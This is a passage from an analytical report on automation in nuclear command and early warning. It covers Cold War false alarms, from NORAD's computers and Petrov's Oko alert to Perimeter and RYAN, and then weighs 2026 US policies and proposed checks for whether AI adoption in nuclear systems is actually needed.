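GAO concluded that neither the purchasing rules nor any other directive had caused the false alarms, which would include the 1970 order to use standard machines. The November alarm came from a mistake in testing procedure, and the June alarms came from a bad chip and missing checks on outgoing messages. The main computer had worked correctly. DeLauer pointed out at his hearing that the failed circuit board belonged to the equipment connecting that computer to the communication lines.

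The choice of computer caused delay, extra spending and missing functions. It may also have contributed indirectly to the alarms, because NORAD might have built a separate test site or better message checks if it had spent less effort adapting the standard software. The National Security Archive also describes the system as overworked in November 1979. But no public document shows that NORAD wanted either safeguard and gave it up for lack of money or computing power.

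The faults GAO had publicly warned about did not set off the alarms. GAO's list of its earlier recommendations covers management, new computers, electrical power and an end to the standard, but not separate testing or checks on messages. Even if the Air Force had followed all that advice before September 1979, the same alarms might still have happened.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater instead blamed the purchasing rules. They objected that the government bought warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, which they said guaranteed that the equipment would be out of date, and they wanted an exemption. Purchasing was indeed slow. One Pentagon request for permission to buy computers passed through 168 hands. But GAO had the better explanation for 427M, since NORAD bought the machines on time and the delays came afterwards.

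The Pentagon finally released the warning system from the standard in August 1981. In March 1982 a House committee called the system dangerously obsolete (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'*). In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress that the old computers were still running and that replacements would not be ready before 1992. Reliable backup power, which GAO had been requesting since the late 1970s, was due that November. False events had also continued. In April 1991 GAO found that the replacement would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had told Congress, and that the Air Force was again postponing requirements to stay on schedule.

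Like Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 order on AI, the 1970 order to standardise applied a general policy to commands with very different tasks. Hegseth's order is less rigid because each command picks its own projects. A warning command could choose a project that suits machine learning and leave its missile-tracking software alone, an option NORAD did not have.

### The moon over Greenland

According to the National Security Archive, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon on 5 October 1960 and reported a missile attack, but officers quickly recognised the alarm as false. The radar's designers had overlooked the possibility of such echoes.

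A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes roughly 2.6 seconds to return, while an echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away takes about a thirtieth of a second. The radar sent pulses much more often than every 2.6 seconds. A late echo of an old pulse could therefore register as a prompt echo of a new one, making the moon appear to be a few thousand kilometres away.

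The Pentagon wanted the radar because it could give about 15 minutes' warning of missiles, and there were no warning satellites yet. The main alternative was to make the bombers less dependent on warning, for instance by keeping some in the air. There is no public evidence that anyone had raised the problem of the moon before the radar entered service. Officers knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which was useful evidence from outside the sensor data. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

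### Soviet satellites and Petrov's alarm

The Soviet Union planned its warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), in the early 1970s as part of a network that would make launch on warning possible. Their infrared and visible-light sensors could detect a missile with its engine burning against space, but not against the Earth, so the satellites had to watch American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the edge of the planet.

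*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that only seven of the first 13 Soviet early-warning satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a charge that destroyed the satellite if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were lost that way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

The Soviet military accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, although the system never had more than two working satellites that year. It needed at least four to keep one in position at all times. Until 1981 the satellites' orbits were also shifted too far west to see launches from the American missile bases, and they were probably observing test launches from California. Podvig finds it hard to see how the system could have been operational in 1978, and suggests that the military was mainly accepting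 the ground control centre.

The Soviet military fixed some problems before placing Oko on full combat duty in 1982. It moved the orbits in early 1981 and had seven working satellites the next year, enough to watch the missile bases continuously. But the satellites and software continued to malfunction after Oko entered full service.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre south-west of Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Podvig attributes the error to software that did not properly handle reflected sunlight.

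Petrov's reasoning suited the system's purpose. Podvig argues that in practice the Soviet Union needed early warning to detect an attack large enough to threaten its ability to retaliate, not isolated launches. A report of five missiles was therefore among the least likely to justify a response. If the same error had produced a report of 500, Petrov could not have doubted it for being too small, and he would have had to rely on the radars and his distrust of the software.

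Podvig does not establish whether the designers knew about the sunlight problem before 1982, but they did know that the satellites were unreliable. The alternatives to relying on the satellites were to rely on the radars, which would give less warning time, or to ensure that enough missiles would survive a first strike to make launching on warning unnecessary.

### Perimeter and RYAN

Perimeter, a Soviet system dating from the 1980s, was designed to transmit a launch order even if the leadership was dead. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and no contact with the leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

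The National Security Archive calls this "semi-automatic" because officers still had to act. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, later said that designers had also considered a version with no one in the bunker, but the military rejected it. Other former officials have described the system as more automatic than Yarynich did, and Russia has not released the documents that would show which account is correct.

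By Yarynich's account, Soviet planners saw the danger of full automation and addressed it before the system entered service, but their solution was only partial. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people would hold the launch orders, with so much automation around them. They would be underground, cut off from their superiors, with little independent information about what had happened. No false launch by Perimeter is publicly known, but the system was meant to be switched on only in a crisis, so it may have had very few chances to fail.

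In 1981 the KGB, under Yuri Andropov, and Soviet military intelligence began RYAN, a programme to judge whether the West was preparing to strike, and tried to automate part of that judgement. The name came from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad reported signs such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual appeals for blood donors. A 1990 review for the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, since declassified, also described a KGB computer model that weighed about 40,000 military, political and economic factors to compare Soviet and American strength.

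RYAN, like any system for inferring intent, had no recorded nuclear attacks to check its warning signs against, so the weights given to them reflected what its designers already believed. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, KGB stations had to report alarming signs even when their own officers did not believe them. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirming the fear that had led it to request them.

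RYAN's known fault was in its reporting, and a better computer would not have fixed it. The KGB could have asked its officers for their own assessments alongside the list of signs, including reasons to think that no attack was coming. Historians still disagree about how much RYAN contributed to Soviet anxiety in autumn 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

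### Floppy disks until 2019

Some nuclear equipment changed little for decades. In 2016 GAO found that the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which coordinates American missiles, bombers and tanker aircraft, still ran on an IBM Series/1. IBM introduced this computer in 1976 (WRVO, 2016). The system stored data on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019, when the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage.

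Keeping the old disk-based system had advantages, because the staff knew its faults and an attacker could not reach it over the internet. But the decision to keep it may not have been deliberate restraint. A Pentagon spokeswoman said in 2016 that the system remained in use because it still worked. When the Air Force later replaced the disks, it changed how the system stored data without giving software any new role in decisions.

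GAO, however, presented the system as an example of neglect. The federal government was spending about three-quarters of its technology budget on operating and maintaining existing systems, and GAO's David Powner told Congress that billions were being wasted. Spare parts for the old computer were hard to find. The Pentagon had planned to replace the storage by 2017, so it stayed in use for the last two years because of a delay, not a decision to keep it.

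Both explanations may be partly true, and the public record does not show whether anyone compared a newer system with the old one and decided to wait. With the disks, a nuclear command could go on sending orders for decades without the latest technology. That is not evidence that the older technology made it safer, because there was no comparable command using newer equipment.

### The cases together

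| Case | Who wanted it | Main alternative | Faults known beforehand | Fixed before service? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland radar, 1960 | Pentagon, for missile warning | Bombers less dependent on warning | None publicly known | No | Took the moon for an attack; officers soon dismissed the alarm |
| NORAD's standard computers, 1979 | Joint Chiefs and Air Force, over NORAD's protest | Computers bought for NORAD's own needs | Low capacity, weak power supply, split management | No | Delay and missing functions; the false alarms had other causes |
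| Oko satellites, 1982 | Soviet military, for launch on warning | Radars, or forces that could wait | Unreliable satellites and software | Coverage yes, reliability no | Took sunlight for missiles in 1983 |
| Perimeter, 1980s | Soviet leaders, to guarantee retaliation | Better protected command posts | Danger of launch without human judgement | Partly, by keeping officers in the bunker | No false launch publicly known |
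| RYAN, 1981 | KGB leadership | Analysts free to report doubts | No real attacks to test it against | No | Alarming reports; effect on Soviet leaders disputed |
| Floppy disks, to 2019 | Unclear whether anyone chose to keep them | Newer storage | Obsolete parts | Old system kept | No false order publicly known |

NORAD's computers come closest to unneeded adoption, though they are an imperfect example. NORAD did need computers because, as Hart and Goldwater wrote, no one could have combined data from satellites and radars around the world in time without them. But it did not need the particular computer it got, which was chosen under a general policy that overrode NORAD's own judgement. Bureaucratic politics can lead to unneeded adoption when a policy imposes technology on a command, as well as when a command asks for more than it needs.

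The table can't be used to estimate how often automation fails. Auditors and senators investigated NORAD because something had gone wrong, and few people write histories of systems that worked. One source does include successes. In 1980 the Air Force's inspector general reviewed whether nine purchases of warning equipment, seven of sensors and two of command centres, had met their users' needs. Only two had not, 427M and a radar called the FSS-7. The other seven had presumably begun with problems too, but those problems were resolved or did not matter.

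People may also be worse at catching errors than the record suggests, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left no archive. Hart and Goldwater count 147 formal conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They list four that went on to an assessment by more senior officers, and GAO adds a fifth on 6 June. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes one that began in October 1979, when a falling piece of a rocket registered on a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, as a submarine-launched missile. Another, in March 1980, followed real Soviet training launches, one of which seemed to be heading for the United States.

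Officers made the right decision all 147 times. Even if those decisions were independent, the record would show only that the chance of a wrong one was below about 2%, by the rule of three. The alarms also all occurred in peacetime, and the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that they could have been more dangerous during a confrontation or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

Machine learning would have helped in some of these cases more than others. It would not have prevented a bad chip from altering a message. It might have helped with sunlight if Oko had first recorded several years of reflections for engineers to learn from, but the early satellites seldom lasted that long. The case of the moon over Greenland is more worrying because the system had never been exposed to it. Conventional software failed there too, but engineers could write a rule to exclude the moon,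 and that fix is harder to make in a trained model.

Conventional systems were not always easy to diagnose either. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure of November 1979 or make the suspect chip fail again. Without fully understanding the fault, it could still add a check that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it. The same check on a machine learning system would catch a corrupted message, but not a wrong conclusion that the system had transmitted correctly.

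## Checks before deployment and what the public record shows

NORAD began checking its outgoing messages only after a faulty chip sent bomber crews to their aircraft. Only records from before a system entered service could show that a government now deals with such problems earlier.

Suppose STRATCOM adopts a machine learning tool that ranks incoming warning reports by urgency. Several kinds of record would help show that it had dealt with the known concerns:

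- A statement of need that describes the problem, such as officers overlooking urgent reports, without naming a technology.
- A comparison with at least one option that doesn't use AI, such as a conventional filter or an extra officer on each shift.
- Test results from conditions like those of a crisis, including the false alarms and the reports the tool missed.
- A review by people whose budgets and careers don't depend on the purchase.
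- Cases in which the same officials refused an AI proposal. Officials who approve everything may have seen only good proposals, but they may also have no real standard.

The comparison matters most for detecting unneeded adoption, but it is easy to skip because a tool can pass its tests and enter service without it.

### How much silence can prove

Governments keep many of these records secret, so their absence from public view is often weak evidence. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how weak. Suppose an outsider sees an even chance that STRATCOM compared its new tool with a conventional filter, and that any such comparison has a 10% chance of becoming public. If the outsider then finds nothing:

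odds after = (1 ÷ 1) × (0.9 ÷ 1) = 0.9, or a chance of about 47%

The outsider has learned almost nothing. If comparisons had a 90% chance of becoming public, finding nothing would mean much more:

odds after = (1 ÷ 1) × (0.1 ÷ 1) = 0.1, or a chance of about 9%

The figures are invented, but NC3 is surely closer to the 10% case. Published rules are easier to judge, since anyone can read a directive and see whether it requires a comparison. Officials may also make comparisons it doesn't require. Large American weapons programmes, for example, normally begin with an "analysis of alternatives", in which a service compares several ways of meeting a need. That step could catch unneeded machine learning in a new satellite network. It is less likely to catch a planning tool bought by subscription, or an AI feature that a supplier adds to software already in use.

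### Certification and operational testing

In nuclear certification, officials judge whether equipment is safe, secure and reliable enough to use with nuclear weapons. The military services and their suppliers must comply with it. The rules for NC3 are classified, but certification sets a minimum standard, so a component could pass even if a much simpler one would have passed too.

Certification still indirectly discourages unneeded adoption, because its cost and delay give managers a reason to leave certified equipment alone. This protection is weaker for office software and conventional intelligence tools, which are not part of a nuclear system.

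Machine learning also makes certification harder. In February 2026, over 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), several called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They thought this made generic certification difficult and that the usual ways of evaluating software would probably not be enough. Officials must also either certify each retrained version or freeze the model and give up the improvements. A buyer should consider the drawbacks of both options when comparing machine learning with conventional software.

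The Pentagon's operational test office oversees trials of major systems in realistic conditions. Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025. The services run most operational tests themselves, so the cut does not show that anyone skipped a test of nuclear AI. But a smaller office can examine fewer test plans, just as the Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster. Even with its former staff, the office would mostly have found out whether a chosen system worked, because testers can't run an operational trial of a cheaper alternative that no one has built.

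### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which requires a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public.

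The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such systems before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. These officials must verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design makes failures unlikely and limits their consequences, and that testing is realistic. They do not have to show that a weapon without autonomy would do the job worse.

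The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs assesses the military requirement for autonomous weapons, and this check comes closest to a test of need. But combatant commanders have a duty to identify operational needs that such weapons might meet, which could encourage them to start with the technology and look for a use.

The directive does not mention nuclear weapons, and most of NC3 lies outside it because it excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. It would not cover an early-warning satellite, a program that routes messages or a tool that summarises the president's options.

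On a literal reading of the directive, a system that automatically launched nuclear missiles at preselected targets could count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software decides when to fire, and people choose the targets of nuclear missiles in advance. The definitions were clearly not designed around nuclear launch. The drafters presumably did not intend this result, and other rules on nuclear use would still apply.

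The coming update could change what the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Nuclear targeting software might then come under the directive, although a program that only warned of an attack probably would not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead, because people routinely confuse the categories.

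The Deputy Secretary, who also receives the monthly rankings of AI projects, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of four senior officials asks. Section 1061 of a later measure, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires written notice to the congressional defence committees of any waiver. Notice would help Congress spot frequent waivers, but the directive doesn't define urgency.

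It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. According to the outlet, either no programme had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it. In either case, the Pentagon had not used the review to reject a weapon, and the statement does not cover the years since.

### Promises to keep a human in the loop

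In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decisions on nuclear use and for actions that carry them out. The review is a policy document, so a later administration can replace it without asking Congress.

The Biden administration repeated the promise in October 2024, in a framework on AI and national security that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

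The status of the 2022 promise is uncertain. The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, so it leaves the promise unaddressed. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could renew or withdraw it.

Officials continue to use similar language. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which includes this statement, also reports that the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It concerns military targeting in general and does not change nuclear policy. Still, the official's assurance covers only "critical" decisions, so its scope depends on who judges which decisions are critical.

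Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act is harder to discard, because an administration can't repeal a law. It states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* quotes this passage and describes the section as a statement of policy. Such a statement sets out what the United States intends, but does not itself create a test that systems must pass.

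The principle quoted from section 1638 is also narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers carrying out a decision but not informing one. A program could filter the warnings that reach the president without violating the principle. Congress may add to the law, since it had not finished the defence act for 2027 when the National Law Review published *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* in October 2026.

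Other governments have made political promises. Britain and France joined the 2022 commitment, and China agreed to the narrower Biden–Xi statement of 2024. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists these three and the United States as having promised to keep the launch decision under human control. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that is not on the list.

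These promises are hard to check and may mean different things to the governments that made them. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) reports that talks between Washington and Beijing had also stalled by March 2025, and blames Chinese preconditions, including American concessions on Taiwan. In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called on governments to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

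### Human control of a tool no one needs

The Air Force could keep every promise about human control and still replace a cheap, reliable tool with one that can produce false information. For example, it could replace a launch crew's printed checklist with a language model that suggests each step, and require the crew to approve every suggestion. A person would still take part in every action, and only the president could order a launch.

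The existing checks differ in whom they bind, but none of their main standards concerns whether AI is needed:

| Check | Whom it binds | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear certification | Services and suppliers of nuclear equipment | Safe, secure and reliable enough |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon weapons programmes | Enough human judgement, and failures made unlikely |
| Operational testing | Major programmes and others under oversight | Works in realistic conditions |
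| 2022 human-in-the-loop policy | The administration that issued it; present status unclear | A person takes part in informing and executing decisions |
| Section 1638 | US government, as a statement of policy | AI does not compromise nuclear safeguards |
| British, French and Chinese statements | Their governments, politically | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons |

A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 comes closer to a test of need. It directs the department to look first to existing software, open-source programs and commercial products before developing or acquiring anything new, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that it applies to national security systems regardless of cost. An official who followed it strictly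 might keep an old warning filter instead of buying a new model.

However, the preference is for existing software, which can be a commercial language model or a conventional program. The instruction also directs Pentagon components to use AI to modernise their software, and makes quicker types of contract the default. An official could therefore cite the instruction to support either a simple repair or an AI product.

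Trump's memorandum has a similar gap. Agencies must ensure that the AI they choose is "optimized for their intended use". That should help them choose between AI models, but it doesn't require them to consider a database or another member of staff instead of AI.

### What officials and experts have disclosed

Jon Wolfsthal, then head of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, said in 2025 that there was no known standing Pentagon guidance on AI in NC3. That February, the Federation held a workshop for 30 specialists, including people from the executive branch and Congress. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that attendees also knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for assessing uses of AI in NC3, or for comparing AI with other technology or with changes in doctrine.

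The workshop report is the most direct public evidence on whether the United States had a method for identifying unneeded adoption. But the meeting was unclassified, so anyone who knew of secret guidance could not have described it. The 2022 policy and section 1638 already restricted some uses of AI in NC3, so the report goes too far when it states elsewhere that no government guidance existed to manage or constrain such uses. The attendees had not, however, seen a way to judge a proposal that respected those restrictions.

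The government may since have written a requirement to compare AI with simpler means. Trump's June 2026 memorandum called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September and for standard testing methods by 3 October. In the public text, the required methods cover testing, evaluation and verification, and the general standards for AI include reliability, robustness and control. If officials added such a comparison to the classified annex, outsiders could not tell.

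Public statements show more about adoption than about need. The head of STRATCOM said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He connected this with the department's drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which suggests that Hegseth's general order influenced the nuclear command. He also named a task for which machine learning can be well suited, analysing vast streams of data. But in the quoted statement he did not say what else the command tried, or whether it uses the tools in early warning.

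Claims that AI is already part of NC3 can also mislead, because "AI" can mean conventional software. Attendees at the 2025 workshop broadly agreed that AI was already in use, mainly in early warning and signal processing. But the Federation of American Scientists explains that American nuclear forces use "classic AI", which is programmed with rules, to combine warning data from several command centres. The workshop therefore provides no evidence that early warning uses machine learning, or that machine learning was introduced there without proper checks.

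A lack of published test results is harder to interpret, because a careful government might test thoroughly and release nothing. An audit can reveal more about management than about performance, as GAO's 2025 criticism of the Pentagon's data-sharing effort did. Auditors could take the same approach to nuclear AI by asking each programme for its statement of need and the alternatives it costed, then publishing how many programmes had both.

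Refusals leave even fewer traces, because a proposal rejected at a meeting produces no contract. The Pentagon has been slow to use AI in nuclear forces, but this may not be because it refused proposals. Workshop participants with government experience attributed the delay to old equipment that is hard to connect to AI, some start-ups having little to sell, a lack of money from Congress, and unwillingness to take risks with NC3. Only the last reason involves a judgement about AI, and other participants thought that leaders were often more open to AI than their staff.

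A refusal would be good evidence of whether officials had considered the need for AI if the record included the reason. For example, if they rejected a system because the existing filter did as well in trials, we would know that someone had compared the two. We could learn little about how carefully they had thought about need from a rejection for lack of funds.

### The risk framework

The Federation's framework memo, written by a policy fellow, proposes a standard way to assess AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of the warhead stockpile. Five bodies would develop it, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the NNSA. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for American nuclear weapons.

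Assessors would measure how often a model generates false information when given data like that it would handle in service. They would watch operators use the model in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system to see how the model and its operators respond. These trials would address automation bias much better than a rule that a person must approve the output.

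These checks would not reliably catch unneeded adoption, because the memo contains no comparison with a method that doesn't use AI. Suppose the framework required a warning tool to flag 95% of simulated launches. A new model that flagged 97% would pass. If the old software flagged 96% but no one had tested it, the buyer wouldn't know that the model added only one percentage point.

Measuring a gap that small takes many trials. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a standard formula gives:

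trials for each system ≈ 7.85 × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.04) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

A simulator can generate 5,300 launches, but no one can run that many trials with tired officers, so a trial with people could detect only a larger difference. That might be enough for a purchase decision, since a buyer has little reason to accept new kinds of failure for a benefit too small for such a trial to detect. The exception would be a tool that helped only in rare but very dangerous situations, which testers would have to study separately.

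The choice of assessors is another weakness. The AI office ranks the department's AI projects by speed and impact, while STRATCOM would use many of the tools. Both have knowledge the assessment needs, but neither is well placed to conclude that a popular project was unnecessary. On the Nuclear Weapons Council, the AI office could explain a model's faults to officials who don't understand the technology, but it could also become another advocate for buying AI.

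The Federation's workshop report already recommends making the missing comparison. It calls for a rigorous assessment, before anyone introduces AI, of whether changes in doctrine, reorganisation or simpler upgrades could bring similar benefits at lower risk. The workshop's main example was decision time. AI might give a president a few more minutes, but a government can gain time in other ways, and some participants feared that AI would instead encourage leaders to decide faster. With this assessment added, the framework would test whether AI is needed as well as whether it is safe.

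### AI-informed fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent search for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Congress ordered one for American nuclear systems in the defence act for 2022, about four years before Hegseth's order to adopt AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews periodically and to cover AI in them.

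Isabelle Williams argues that earlier reviews rested on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement remained central and that technology could be tested adequately. She also wants governments to find out where AI is in use, including in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. This inventory would also help with unneeded adoption, because governments have to know a tool is in use before they can question whether it is needed.

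These reviews would be more independent than the proposed framework and cover more of the conventional systems that influence nuclear staff. But their purpose is to prevent accidental or unauthorised use, so a tool that only wasted money could pass. They would be more likely to catch unneeded AI that created a weakness. Reviewers would have to be free to recommend removing the component that caused the weakness, not just adding safeguards. The office that owned the component would then have to explain why it was needed.

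The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits of whether they follow best practice. These reports would give outsiders more information, but their value for detecting unneeded adoption would depend on what they had to cover. If an office had to list only risks and safeguards, it could leave out why it needed the tool. Requiring it to also state the problem and the simplest alternative considered would let auditors see when either was missing.

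### Secrecy and speed

Defence officials could object that outside review is impractical because reviewers without clearances can't examine a classified system, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time reviewers with clearances finish. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledged the first problem at its 2026 roundtable. It notes that many nuclear uses of AI will probably be classified or run on isolated networks, so the government may need new ways for operators, evaluators, developers and national laboratories to work together securely.

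A review can be independent without being public. GAO and the Air Force's inspector general examined NORAD's warning computers during the Cold War. The national laboratories employ people with security clearances who understand both nuclear weapons and machine learning, but the laboratories have partnerships with AI companies and may be less detached reviewers than auditors.

A government could also disclose that a review took place without publishing the results. An enemy would learn very little about a service's sensors from a statement that it had compared three options for a warning tool, one of them without machine learning. If governments did this routinely, silence about a particular system would be much stronger evidence that no one had made the comparison.

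The objection about speed is stronger for commercial models, which change from month to month, so a six-month study of one version could be out of date when it is published. But the problem and the alternatives to AI change more slowly. Reviewers could measure once how well a conventional filter sorts warning reports, then compare each new model with that baseline. Later, better models might pass even if earlier ones failed.

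Attendees at the 2025 workshop thought much of the American NC3 equipment was too old to run AI at present, which gives officials time to agree on criteria before they install any. They also thought people outside government could do much of the conceptual work on alternatives without classified information.

Delay can also do harm. If a better classifier would halve false alarms, holding it back for a year leaves officers to deal with a year of false alarms it would have prevented. Reviewers could limit the delay by matching the amount of testing to how the tool will be used. A few weeks of side-by-side trials may be enough for a maintenance tool, while software that assesses an attack should be tested for far longer.

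The 2026 roundtable report similarly recommends starting with uses where failure is manageable, and requiring new review, testing and authorisation before a tool moves to a more sensitive function. Such a rule could have applied when the Pentagon extended Maven from labelling vehicles to helping analysts interpret intent. Officials would have had to justify the new use separately, and the natural comparison would have been with the analysts' existing methods.

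No review can recreate a nuclear crisis. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a crisis, and that exercises are crucial but insufficient. He therefore favours precaution. If trials can't show that a machine learning system is better than a simpler one, the cautious choice is the system whose failures engineers understand.
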